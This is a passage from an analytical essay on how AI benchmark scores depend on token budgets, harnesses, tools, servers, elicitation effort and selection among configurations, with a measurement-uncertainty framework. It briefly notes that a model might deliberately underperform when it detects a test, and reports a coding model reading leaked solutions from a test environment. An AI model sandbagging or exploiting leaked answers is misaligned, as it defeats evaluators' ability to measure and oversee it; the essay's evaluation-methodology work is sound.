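| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe their budgets as one to three orders of magnitude above the usual ones, but this is not true at the top of the range for the two software benchmarks. They conclude that these benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond typical budgets. This is doubtful for Terminal-Bench, because the budget rose by only 37%, and a gain of 1.3 points is large for such a small increase. The 7.3 million figure is also the researchers' own conversion from a time limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the gain on the two software benchmarks at about 25%, because it starts from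 1 million tokens.

### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues drew a curve of performance against tokens for each model and called it flat if it rose by less than 1 point per tenfold increase at the end. They calculated that rate from the last doubling of the budget:

rate = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the score in per cent and B is the largest budget. A model that scores 60.0% at 5 million tokens and 60.6% at 10 million has a rate of 2 points, so its curve is still rising.

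By this rule, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models with results on the hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, every curve was flat within the usual 16,000 tokens. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while the later models mostly kept improving.

The gap between model generations therefore depends on the budget. On the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, newer models tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in budget, so their lead grew. The other three benchmarks with enough tasks to compare showed no such clear trend. Newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks, and solving them more consistently, rather than by using fewer tokens.

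Time horizons also depend on the token budget. On AISI's hacking challenges, the 80% horizon of the leading models was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, partly because longer tasks need more tokens and a low limit cuts them off first. An expert would need an estimated 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

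### What one figure from the curve means

Let κᵢ be the number of tokens that attempt i has used when it first produces a correct answer. If N is the number of attempts, the score at a budget of t tokens is:

S(t) = (number of attempts with κᵢ ≤ t) / N

Suppose a model solves three of four tasks, after 0.5, 3 and 20 million tokens. Its score is 25% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 50% at 10 million and 75% at 50 million. All three values fit the description "the share of these tasks that the model solves", so an evaluator has to either include one budget in the definition or make the whole curve of score against budget the measurand.

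Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, list the conditions in full. They measure A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B), the expected success rate of a model M following a procedure π, where D is the task distribution, I the information the model can see, E the environment, H the harness and B the budget. They describe the measured rate as an estimate of A for that configuration, not as an intrinsic property of the model.

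AISI calls a score a lower bound if scores are still rising with budget. It is a lower bound on the score at larger budgets, but it can be a good estimate of the score at its own budget. Whether to look for the upper limit depends on what the evaluation is for.

For some tasks, evaluators can roughly convert scores between budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of points. If going from 1 to 2 million tokens adds 4 points, going from 25 to 50 million should also add about 4. This resembles the engineer's formula for steel, except that evaluators have to measure the slope for each model and benchmark, and every curve has to flatten before 100%. Under this rule, the last few points take many more tokens. In that work, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when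 the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, though a run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average.

The curve S(t) can't fall, because an attempt keeps its credit once it has found a correct answer, but a real system can do worse with a larger budget. Yang and colleagues gave five inexpensive models 100 programming problems each. With one answer per problem, the models solved 419 out of 500. With up to four times the budget, each model wrote three answers and then picked one, and the total fell to 376, with the models often failing to return a usable choice. Keeping the first available answer when that happened raised the total to 437, and choosing by the example tests supplied with each problem raised it to 453. All three selection methods used the same candidate answers, so stating the budget doesn't define the score unless the report also explains how the system uses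 it.

McFadyen and colleagues found something similar when they divided a fixed budget among ten shorter attempts and scored them by pass@10. On average, this raised the score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did better with one long attempt.

### Telling the model whether it is right

Allowing more than one submission raised the average score on every main benchmark, with gains ranging from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9 points without it. Feedback also helped significantly on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks.

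Feedback changes the quantity measured. Like pass@k, a score with feedback assumes a reliable check on each try, which a physician with a difficult case usually doesn't have. Feedback would also let a model guess its way through multiple-choice questions, in at most five tries if there are five options, so McFadyen and colleagues removed those questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

Their condition without feedback also relies on the answer key, because an attempt counts as solved if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer, results fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A user without the answer key would probably rely on the last answer, so scoring only that answer gives a result closer to what she would get.

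### Reasoning effort

McFadyen and colleagues chose high reasoning-effort settings and allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per reply, a limit that was separate from the total budget.

This setting had a large effect for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, but other tests have found little or none. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether systems can organise scattered information, high effort made GPT-5.6 Terra use 12% more tokens and changed its mean score by −1.0 points (95% interval −3.0 to 0.7). *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports no significant effect of sampling settings or reasoning budget in any of eight combinations of model and benchmark.

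A reasoning-effort label such as "high" also doesn't specify an amount of computing, so a report is clearer if it includes the number of tokens used. Sometimes the setting never reaches the model. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss-120B on Amazon's servers through OpenRouter, the service did not pass on the reasoning effort correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels.

### Tools and internet access

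In AISI's study, the models could run programs on Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, but had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench. The FrontierMath score therefore describes what a model can work out with a computer, while the Humanity's Last Exam score describes what it can answer from its training and written reasoning alone. "Accuracy on the rainfall task" could likewise mean accuracy with or without tools. A model without tools would have to add up each month's measurements in text, and a mistake in the addition would lower its score. If the model can run a short program to do the adding, the task mostly tests whether it notices the −99.

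Internet access also changes what a score measures, because a model may find the answer instead of working it out. Epoch AI warns that an agent with web access may find the original data set or sites that have copied parts of it, so evaluators have to keep updating a list of banned sites. Even without internet access, the answer may already be on the machine. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment apparently contained each project's full history, including later changes, and the model read the solutions there.

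Blocking access can also change which tasks the score covers, as it did in OpenAI's offline run of OSWorld 2.0. Allowing access creates problems over time, because the outside world changes. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists three kinds of fault that the benchmark's maintainers fixed in 28 of its 89 tasks. One was that outside software had changed since the release.

### Memory limits and crashes

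Another of those faults was that resource limits were too tight for valid solutions to finish. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. On Anthropic's servers, any task that briefly exceeded its allowance crashed, while the service behind the public leaderboard tolerated short excesses. Anthropic's scores didn't match the leaderboard, and up to 6% of its tasks failed because of crashes mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

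Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time.

| Resources | Tasks that crashed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | Within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

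Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes and did little for the score, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times and no limit, crashes fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Prevented crashes would explain less than half of that rise even if every one had become a success. The rest came from the model using approaches that need a lot of memory. In one task about fitting a statistical model, some models start by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves with basic tools and finish.

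Extra memory below the threefold mark thus removes a measurement error, but above it, extra memory changes what the benchmark measures. Tight limits favour models that write efficient programs, while generous limits favour models that make good use of resource-intensive tools. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the run stops, chosen so that the scores at the two differ by no more than noise. Similarly, an engineer specifies 20 °C with a tolerance small enough not to affect the rod's reported length.

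The six points come from one Claude model on one benchmark. Scores for Anthropic's other models moved in the same direction, but by different amounts. On SWE-bench, giving 227 problems up to five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched the set-ups.

Terminal-Bench's developers used the same method to set resources for version 4.0. They also gave every task a limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely or never reach. Their numbering system requires a new major version whenever the tasks or the agent's resources change, and evaluators then have to rerun their tests.

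### One open model from fifteen providers

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open model such as GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and many companies sell access to what is nominally the same model. Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 and several other open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs for each. According to The Decoder, GLM-4.6 scored about 80% with the best of 15 providers, including Together, and below 40% with Mancer and AtlasCloud.

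Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, so part of the gap comes from the service rather than the model's replies. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or cut-off replies. The causes Epoch lists, including those it found for other open models, can be sorted by whether anyone made a mistake.

| Cause | Fault or setting |
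|---|---|
| Refused requests, or replies that end early for no stated reason | Fault |
| A token limit lower than the provider advertises | Fault |
| A reasoning-effort setting that does not reach the model | Fault |
| A published token limit too low for the benchmark | Setting |
| The evaluator's ten-minute time limit per reply | Setting |
| Different hardware or software for running the model | Setting, unless it has a bug |
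| A reply that repeats itself until the tokens run out | Unclear |

Epoch dropped providers whose published limits were too low for a model. gpt-oss-120B, for example, needs more than 32,000 tokens to take GPQA-Diamond properly.

Legitimate settings can still produce large differences in score. Providers often store a model's numbers with fewer bits to make it faster and cheaper to run. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B. On average, the six that used 8 bits per number scored lower than the 13 that used 16, by 5.5 points on a set of mathematics problems and by 9 points on the 2025 AIME. These figures are approximate, since the paper gives the largest AIME gap as 12.5 points in one place and 9.5 in another. An 8-bit version is a legitimate product if the provider labels it, but customers who buy it without a label may assume its scores are the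 original model's.

The software that runs the model can also affect its score. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, ran three models with five such programs on six benchmarks and found that changing the program could significantly change a score, even with greedy decoding. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a difference is a fault. *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's output with that of a trusted copy of the model, but a large difference may come from degraded service or merely from using a different format to mark conversation turns.

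Whether an evaluator should remove the faults depends on the measurand. If it is "GLM-4.6's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond", a refused request is an error in the measurement, and she should repeat the request until she gets a reply. Epoch does this for the scores it normally publishes, and it suggests that the developer's own service can serve as a reference. If the measurand is "the share of questions that a customer of this provider gets answered correctly", the refusals belong in the score, because the customer gets them too.

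## Should an evaluation measure typical or best performance?

An evaluation can measure *best-elicited performance*, which is what a model can do, or *typical performance*, which is what a customer gets. If GLM-4.6 refuses a request, an evaluator measuring best-elicited performance repeats it until the model answers, while one measuring typical performance counts the refusal as a failure. The choice also affects which reasoning effort, token budget and number of attempts to use. Psychologists have drawn a similar distinction between two kinds of test for people since the mid-twentieth century.

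### What people can do and what they do

The psychologist Lee Cronbach divided the tests that employers give to job applicants into tests of maximum performance and tests of typical performance. A vocabulary test measures maximum performance, because applicants know that they should get the best score they can. Cronbach wrote that a test of typical performance investigates "not what the person can do but what he does" (quoted in Klehe and Latham, 2008, *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*). He gave the example of an employer who wants to know whether an employee stays courteous in her daily work, when she is not on her best behaviour.

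In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the distinction to the work of supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance by the average number of items a cashier scanned in a shift and the number of cancelled entries, and maximum performance by speed and accuracy over short timed periods. The two kinds of measure correlated only slightly, according to Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, so a timed test would have been a poor guide to which cashiers were fastest on an ordinary day.

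A later meta-analysis estimated the correlation between typical and maximum performance at 0.42. If both are normally distributed, the person with the higher maximum performance also has the higher typical performance in about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation varied with task complexity, the type of performance measure and the study setting.

The correlation may be weak partly because the comparisons are poor. Sackett wrote in 2007 that a fair comparison has to measure typical and best performance reliably, in the same way, at the same level of detail and at the same time, and that field studies generally don't. Klehe and Anderson came close to meeting these conditions in a laboratory in *Working Hard and Working Smart*. They had 138 people spend an hour and a half looking up prices on the websites of two computer shops. The experimenter left the room, came back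 after about 45 minutes, watched each person work for five minutes and left again.

| | Before | While watched | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Clicks per minute on the task | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |

The participants found prices 24% to 34% faster while the experimenter watched. They worked harder, since their search strategies were no more efficient than before and slightly less efficient than afterwards. A person's speed while watched correlated 0.65 with their speed before and 0.49 with their speed after. A person finds only about four prices in five minutes, so luck weakens these correlations. Correcting them for the reliabilities that Klehe and Anderson report gives about 0.90 and 0.72. In this experiment, watching people changed how fast they worked much more than it changed how they ranked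 by speed.

Cascio and Aguinis point out that applicants take hiring tests under conditions that bring out maximum performance, whereas supervisors judge employees over months of ordinary work. They think this mismatch may partly explain why it is hard to develop hiring tests that account for more than 25% of the variation in job performance. An evaluator creates the same mismatch if she spends weeks tuning a system for a benchmark and then uses the score to predict how well the system will work in an office.

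### Which conditions have a counterpart in a machine

Klehe and Anderson give Sackett's three conditions for maximum performance in people: they know they are being evaluated, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the evaluation is short enough for them to stay focused. Under these conditions nearly everyone is highly motivated, so differences between people should mostly reflect ability. Klehe and Latham found support for this among 167 business students, who rated each other's teamwork. Ability and motivation both predicted teamwork over the term, but only ability predicted it in a five-day period of maximum performance.

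The first condition, awareness of being tested, doesn't apply well to AI models. A model may notice signs in a prompt that it is being tested, and its replies may change, but there is no general reason to expect them to improve as people's work does. It could even underperform deliberately, and then the evaluator's best score would be too low however hard she tried.

A model's reasoning-effort setting closely resembles an instruction to a person to try hard. The setting made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. An evaluator can set a model's effort directly, whereas a person may ignore the instruction.

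The third condition, a short test, tends to hide a model's best performance, because models usually score higher with a larger token budget. People do their best over short periods because they get tired and bored. The closest equivalents for a model are a conversation that exceeds its context window and a tendency to stop too early. A harness can often deal with both by summarising old turns and prompting the model to continue.

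A more basic difference is that an employer can give every applicant the same room and instructions, and then credit the result to the applicant. A model's best result also depends on the evaluator, who writes the prompts, chooses the harness and sometimes trains the model further. Evaluators call this effort *elicitation*. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance they measured and the performance a better attempt would have produced.

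Further training, or *fine-tuning*, is the hardest kind of elicitation to classify because it changes the numbers inside the model. One could argue that it produces a different system, much as a six-month course between two tests changes an applicant, or that it only brings out what the original training put there. An evaluator doesn't need to settle this in general, because the relevance of fine-tuning depends on how people can use the model. What users could get by fine-tuning is relevant if the developer will publish the model for anyone to download, but mostly irrelevant if customers can only send it prompts.

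### Ruling out a danger or predicting use

Suppose a developer has to show that its model can't carry out attacks on company networks. An evaluator gives the model 100 practice attacks, with a plain prompt and one attempt each, and it succeeds at 20. This is good evidence that the model can succeed at about 20% of such attacks, but poor evidence that it can't do better. A real attacker would rewrite the prompt, add tools and try again. If a week of such work raised the success rate to 55%, the 20% result would have understated the risk.

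A high score doesn't have this problem. If the model had succeeded at 80 of the 100 attacks with the plain prompt, the evaluator would already know it was dangerous, and elicitation could only add detail. The case for measuring best performance is therefore strongest when the score is low and somebody wants to rely on it being low.

Suppose a firm wants to know how many invoices a model will process correctly. Its staff will write short requests, leave the settings alone and accept the first answer. If specialists can get the model to process 95% of invoices correctly but the staff can only get 80%, relying on the best score would lead the firm to plan for 50 errors per thousand invoices when it will have 200.

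The two quantities can also rank models differently:

| | Typical score | Best score found |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 75 |
| Model B | 60 | 85 |

The firm should buy A, unless it plans to hire the specialists. Someone worried about misuse should pay more attention to B.

Typical performance is not automatically the better defined of the two. The staff of one firm may write careful prompts and those of another may not, so "typical" needs a stated group of users, just as an average over prompts needs a stated set of prompts. But once the evaluator has described the group, she can sample requests from it and attach a standard uncertainty to the average. She can't do the same for the best possible performance, because a configuration she hasn't tried might always do better. (A *configuration* here means one combination of prompt, harness and settings.)

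### What safety frameworks ask for

Several developers have published frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. In these frameworks, developers mostly aim to measure something near best performance, which they describe in terms of the effort someone puts into eliciting it.

Anthropic's 2025 policy asked evaluators to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from better scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and to test versions of the model without the safety training that makes it refuse. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework aimed to approximate the full capability that the attacker in its threat scenario could extract. It called for the most capable settings, a model that rarely refuses and the best available scaffolds. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework words its aim differently, seeking to give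 the model scaffolding so that the tests also cover the systems people are likely to build with it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines these ideas. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation, and to matching both what people who want to misuse the model could realistically achieve and the conditions in which the developer expects people to use it.

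These descriptions identify different measurands, because a skilled criminal group, an ordinary software company and the best specialists in the field would each get a different score from the same model. Each description is still better than "the model's capability", because it specifies whose effort the evaluator should imitate. The evaluator then has to turn it into a procedure, such as two engineers working for three weeks with a set token budget.

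Both the score and the threshold it is compared with need clear definitions. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 2 April clarified the threshold for AI systems that do AI research, after readers noted that the wording could be clearer. One of the phrases in question concerned AI doubling the rate of progress. If careful readers interpret a threshold differently, more elicitation cannot establish whether a model has reached it.

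METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing whether AI systems are dangerous because they can act autonomously, and suggested that its elicitation guidelines would help with any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities. METR tried to design the protocol so that it doesn't assume much more danger than there is. An evaluator could allow for an elicitation gap by adding 40 points to every score, but she would then classify harmless models as dangerous.

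Evaluators can narrow the gap by looking at why the model failed. Some failures are *spurious*, meaning that a modest fix, such as correcting the format in which the model calls a tool, would probably remove them. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that evaluators will overestimate performance if they wrongly treat other failures as spurious. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and an evaluator excludes 20 of the 60 failures as spurious. The success rate rises from 40% to 50%. If only 10 of those failures were really spurious, the rate should have been about 44%.

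### How much elicitation adds

Measured gains from seeking a model's best performance range from nothing to a multiple of the original score. In 2025, a Princeton-led group studied what an attacker could do with a modest amount of computing, equivalent to eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The attacker could sample repeatedly, allow longer attempts, refine the prompts, train the model on its own successful attempts and redesign the steps the agent followed. On InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises, these methods improved the agent's performance by more than 40% relative to its starting point. A 40% relative gain could be a rise from 50% to 70%, or from 10% to 14%, so the figure can't be added to a score from another test.

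The gain from changing a set-up depends heavily on how good it was to begin with. Two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 because the first set-up discarded most of the model's earlier reasoning. METR saw no apparent gain from switching to commercial harnesses, probably because its defaults were already good. A large gain therefore shows mainly that the first set-up was weak, and another round of work may not add as much. If one change brings no gain, others still might.

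Some apparent gains are also luck. For example, the jump in Ku's law school admission test did not appear again with a larger set of questions. The more prompts an evaluator tries, the more often she will see lucky gains like this.

### The best of ten equal configurations

Sackett defined a person's maximum performance as what they can produce on demand. He said he could make seven out of ten basketball free throws if he concentrated. If he once made ten in a row, he would attribute it to luck and not count ten as his maximum. At 70% per throw, the chance of making ten in a row is about 3%, but over a hundred sets of ten throws, the chance of at least one perfect set is 94%. Someone who recorded only his best set would probably conclude that he never missed. Klehe and Latham criticise several workplace studies for a version of this mistake, in which the highest value reached under typical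 conditions is treated as maximum performance.

Evaluators make the same mistake when they publish the highest of several scores. Suppose an evaluator tests ten configurations of one model on 600 tasks each, and all ten have a true success rate of 60%. Each score has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so the scores will scatter around 60%, and the highest, which she reports, will probably overstate the true rate.

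Let m be the number of configurations, μ their common true score and σ the standard error. If the errors are normal and independent, the probability that the highest score M is no more than x is:

P(M ≤ x) = Φ((x − μ) / σ)^m

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The formula is a power because the highest score is at most x only if all m scores are. For x = 60, Φ is one half, so the chance that the highest of ten scores is 60 or lower is 1 in 1,024. The chance that it exceeds 64 is about 21%, compared with about 2% for a single score.

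The average of M is μ + eₘσ, where eₘ is the expected maximum of m standard normal variables. For ten configurations, eₘ is about 1.54, so the highest score averages 60 + 1.54 × 2, or about 63%. The extra 3 points come entirely from picking the luckiest result.

Repeating the exercise wouldn't reveal the error, because the highest of ten such scores has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, compared with 2 points for a single score. A second evaluator who also reported the best of ten would probably get about 63% too, and the two might take their agreement as confirmation.

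The bias is smaller if the configurations' scores share some of their error. When all ten configurations take the same 600 tasks, an easy selection of tasks raises every score without affecting which configuration comes first. If half the error variance is shared in this way, the expected excess falls from 3.1 to 2.2 points.

In practice, some configurations really are better than others. The table shows how the highest score changes as the evaluator tries more configurations, in two cases. In the first, every configuration has a true score of 60%, and the measured scores have a standard error of 2 points. In the second, the true scores have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 3 points, and the evaluator measures them without error.

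| Configurations tried | Highest score, luck only (%) | Highest score, real differences only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 61.1 | 61.7 |
| 10 | 63.1 | 64.6 |
| 100 | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| 1,000 | 66.5 | 69.7 |

The luck column is an error, and more tasks would reduce it. The other column can't be corrected in the same way, because a thorough search does find better configurations. Its values are all true answers to the question "what is the best this model can do?", asked by people who made different efforts. Best performance is therefore loosely defined until the evaluator states how many configurations she tried and how she came up with them. (The normal distribution also puts no ceiling on the search, whereas real scores can't go above 100% and usually level off much earlier.)

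Usually, configurations differ in their true success rates and their scores also contain sampling error. If the true rates of ten configurations have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 3 points, and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score averages 65.5%. The configuration that produced it has a true rate of 63.8% on average, and the best of the ten has a true rate of 64.6% on average. Publishing the highest score therefore tends to overstate both rates.

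### Choosing on one set of tasks and scoring on another

An evaluator can remove the effect of luck by splitting her tasks into two sets. She runs all ten configurations on the first set, picks the highest scorer, and reports that configuration's score on the second. In the example with ten equal configurations, the winner's score on the second set averages 60%, because the luck that helped it win on the first set doesn't carry over.

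If the number of tasks is fixed, splitting them makes the reported score less precise. With 300 tasks in each set instead of 600 in one, its standard error rises from 2 to 2.8 points. Her choice also gets worse on average, because the scores she chooses by are noisier. In the example with real differences, the winner's true success rate is 63.4% on average instead of 63.8%. In return, the split removes the bias from the reported score.

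The method only works if she uses the second set once. If the winning configuration does badly on it and she goes back to try another, the second set has become part of the search. The two sets should also not be too similar. The same trick may work on two repair tasks from one software project, and a prompt that exploits it will score well on both.

The bias makes a poor safety margin, even though overestimating a dangerous capability errs on the side of caution, because its size is unrelated to how much better an attacker could do. The bias is large when an evaluator has few tasks and noisy scores and nearly zero when she has thousands of tasks, so a careful evaluator would get less protection than a careless one. It is clearer to publish the unbiased score, describe the search that produced it, and add an explicit margin for the elicitation gap. No formula gives the size of that margin,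 so it has to come from judgement about who might use the model and from evidence such as how much the score rose in the last week of elicitation.

### The same ambiguity in human baselines

Many evaluations compare an AI system with people, whose typical and best performance also differ. An AI system that found 0.80 correct prices per minute in Klehe and Anderson's experiment would do better than people working alone but worse than people being watched.

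Whoever collects a human baseline also decides how much to pay participants, whether to reward correct answers, how long participants may take and which tools they may use. If ten people take a test of 100 questions and each has a true success rate of 60%, the highest score will average about 67%, because each score has a standard error of 4.9 points. Comparing a model's average score with the highest human score puts the model at a disadvantage, while comparing the best of its many runs with the average person's score gives it an advantage.

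METR measures its time horizons in the time that people take to complete tasks. Suppose people work 29% faster in a measured session than at their desks, which is roughly how much faster they worked when watched in the price experiment. A task that takes 10 hours at a desk would then take 7.8 hours in the session. A model that succeeds on half its attempts at the task would have a horizon of 10 or 7.8 hours, depending on which time is used. The true difference is probably smaller for a task this long, because hardly anyone could keep up the watched pace for a whole day.

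## How would a measurement model declare all these conditions?

The engineer's formula for a rod's length at 20 °C has three inputs: the measured length, the workshop's temperature and the rate at which steel expands. An evaluator who wants to report a benchmark score in the same way needs about ten inputs, most of which are choices, such as which harness to use, rather than instrument readings.

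### Writing the score as a function

Each run of a task produces a reply. Let rᵢⱼ be the reply in run j of task i. It is a random draw, and its probabilities depend on the model m, the harness h, the prompt x, the sampling settings T, the token budget B, the tools U and the servers V:

rᵢⱼ ~ π(· | task i; m, h, x, T, B, U, V)

The aggregation rule g turns the k replies to a task into one score, using the scoring rule c to check them against the stored answer. The benchmark score S is the average over the n tasks in the set D:

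sᵢ = g(rᵢ₁, …, rᵢₖ; c)

S = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ

S is only a reading, since a repeat would give different replies. The measurand Y is the average that S would approach over endless repeats:

Y = f(m, h, x, T, B, U, V, g, c, D)

Nobody can write f out as algebra, but the GUM also accepts a function found by experiment or one that exists only as an algorithm. Here the algorithm is the evaluation script, and evaluators can learn how Y responds to an input by changing that input and rerunning the script.

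JCGM requires f to include every quantity that could contribute significantly to the uncertainty, and it tells metrologists to add inputs when data show that the measurement model is inadequate. Anthropic found that changing memory limits moved a score by 6 points, so an evaluator who had listed only "servers" would now have to add the memory limit.

### Four treatments for each input

An evaluator can fix an input in the definition, average over a stated distribution of its values, correct the result to a reference value, or leave the input open. Leaving it open adds definitional uncertainty, which the evaluator estimates from the spread of scores over several permitted values. The table gives examples of the other three treatments.

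| Input | Fix | Average over | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and reasoning effort | Versions that a service supplied during a month | No known formula |
| Harness | Name, version and configuration | A stated set of harnesses | Add the measured gap to a reference harness |
| Prompt | Full text | Wordings that users write | Add the measured gap to a standard wording |
| Sampling settings | Temperature of 1 | Temperatures that customers set | Use a measured curve of score against temperature |
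| Token budget | 10 million tokens | Budgets that customers set | Use a measured curve of score against budget |
| Tools | List of tools, with or without internet access | The mixture that users have | No known formula |
| Servers | The developer's own service | Providers, weighted by their traffic | Add the measured gap to the developer's service |
| Aggregation rule | Mean over runs | Not meaningful | Recalculate from the stored replies |
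| Scoring rule | Exact rule or judge | Several judges | Recheck a sample by hand |
| Tasks | These 500 | All similar tasks | Adjust for difficulty with a statistical model |

Averaging over aggregation rules makes little sense because a mean and a pass@5 are different quantities, though an evaluator who has kept every reply can often calculate either just as easily. Hardy and colleagues count each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model, so GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort are two entries in their data.

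Fixing an input in the definition doesn't guarantee that the evaluation will use that value. The GUM lists incomplete definition and imperfect realization as separate sources of uncertainty. If the definition sets the temperature to 0 and the provider's software ignores the setting, the evaluation measures a different quantity even though the definition is complete. The evaluator then needs a correction or a row in the uncertainty budget.

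### Which inputs are influence quantities?

The GUM and the third edition of JCGM's VIM define "influence quantity" differently. According to a note in the third edition, the GUM uses the second edition's wider sense, which covers anything besides the measurand that affects the result. The third edition limits the term to a quantity that "does not affect the quantity that is actually measured" but changes how the reading relates to the result. When a micrometer measures a rod's length, the micrometer's temperature is an influence quantity under both definitions, but the rod's temperature is one only under the GUM's, because it changes the length being measured. The third edition allows the rod's temperature to be part of the measurand's definition.

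To apply the third edition's wording to AI, an evaluator can treat the system's success rate in the set-up being run as the quantity actually measured. A factor that could change the marks on replies the system has already given then acts like the temperature of the micrometer, while a factor that works by changing the replies acts like the temperature of the rod.

| Factor | GUM | VIM, third edition |
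|---|---|---|
| Harness, prompt, sampling settings, token budget, tools | Influence quantity | Not one, because it changes how often the system succeeds |
| Server software or number format that alters replies | Influence quantity | Not one, for the same reason |
| Choice of tasks from a larger pool | Influence quantity | Not one, because it changes which success rate is present |
| Errors by the scorer, including a judge model's prompt and temperature | Influence quantity | Influence quantity |
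| Refused requests that the evaluator marks as wrong answers | Influence quantity | Influence quantity, if the measurand is the model's accuracy |

The table omits the model and the aggregation rule because neither wording fits them well. The model is the object whose performance the evaluator measures, like the rod, and the aggregation rule is part of the formula. The table would also omit the scoring rule if the evaluator defined the measurand by it, as in "the share of tasks on which the change passes the stored tests".

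A bare model has no score for the evaluator to correct back to, whereas a rod has a length before anyone measures it with a micrometer. The harness therefore doesn't belong with the micrometer, even though the evaluator uses it to get a reading of the model.

The wording doesn't change what goes into the formula. In the third edition, the rod's actual temperature is still an "input quantity" of the measurement model, and influence quantities can be input quantities too. The distinction helps an evaluator choose a treatment, because she can usually correct for a faulty instrument, but for the harness she has to decide which quantity she wants. Suppose a strict scorer marks 160 of 500 replies wrong. She rechecks 50 of the 160 by hand and finds that 5 are right. About 16 of the 160 are then probably right, so she adds 3.2 points to the score, with a standard uncertainty of about 1.1 points.

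### A budget for a score of 70%

Suppose a model solves 350 of 500 tasks. The report names the model version, the token budget, the tools, the scoring rule and the mean over runs. It leaves the harness, the wording, the provider and the temperature open, and it means the score to apply to similar tasks. For small changes around 70%, the evaluator can approximate f by a sum:

Y = S + δ_D + δ_h + δ_x + δ_V + δ_T

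Each δ is the unknown difference that another set of tasks, harness, prompt, provider or temperature would make. Its best estimate is zero, and it has a standard uncertainty. All the derivatives in the law of propagation are 1, so the variances add.

The evaluator calculates the task term from the usual formula, √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), which is 2.05 points. For the harness term, she runs the tasks with four other harnesses and gets 64%, 69%, 73% and 74%. Together with the original 70%, these scores have a standard deviation of 3.9 points, which she rounds to 4.

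| Source | How she estimates it | Standard uncertainty (points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Formula for 500 tasks | 2.05 | 18% |
| Harness | Standard deviation over 5 harnesses | 4 | 68% |
| Prompt | Standard deviation over 10 wordings | 1.5 | 9% |
| Servers | Other people's comparisons of providers | 1 | 4% |
| Temperature | Judgement that the effect is within about 0.9 points either way | 0.5 | 1% |
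| Total | Root of the summed squares | 4.9 | 100% |

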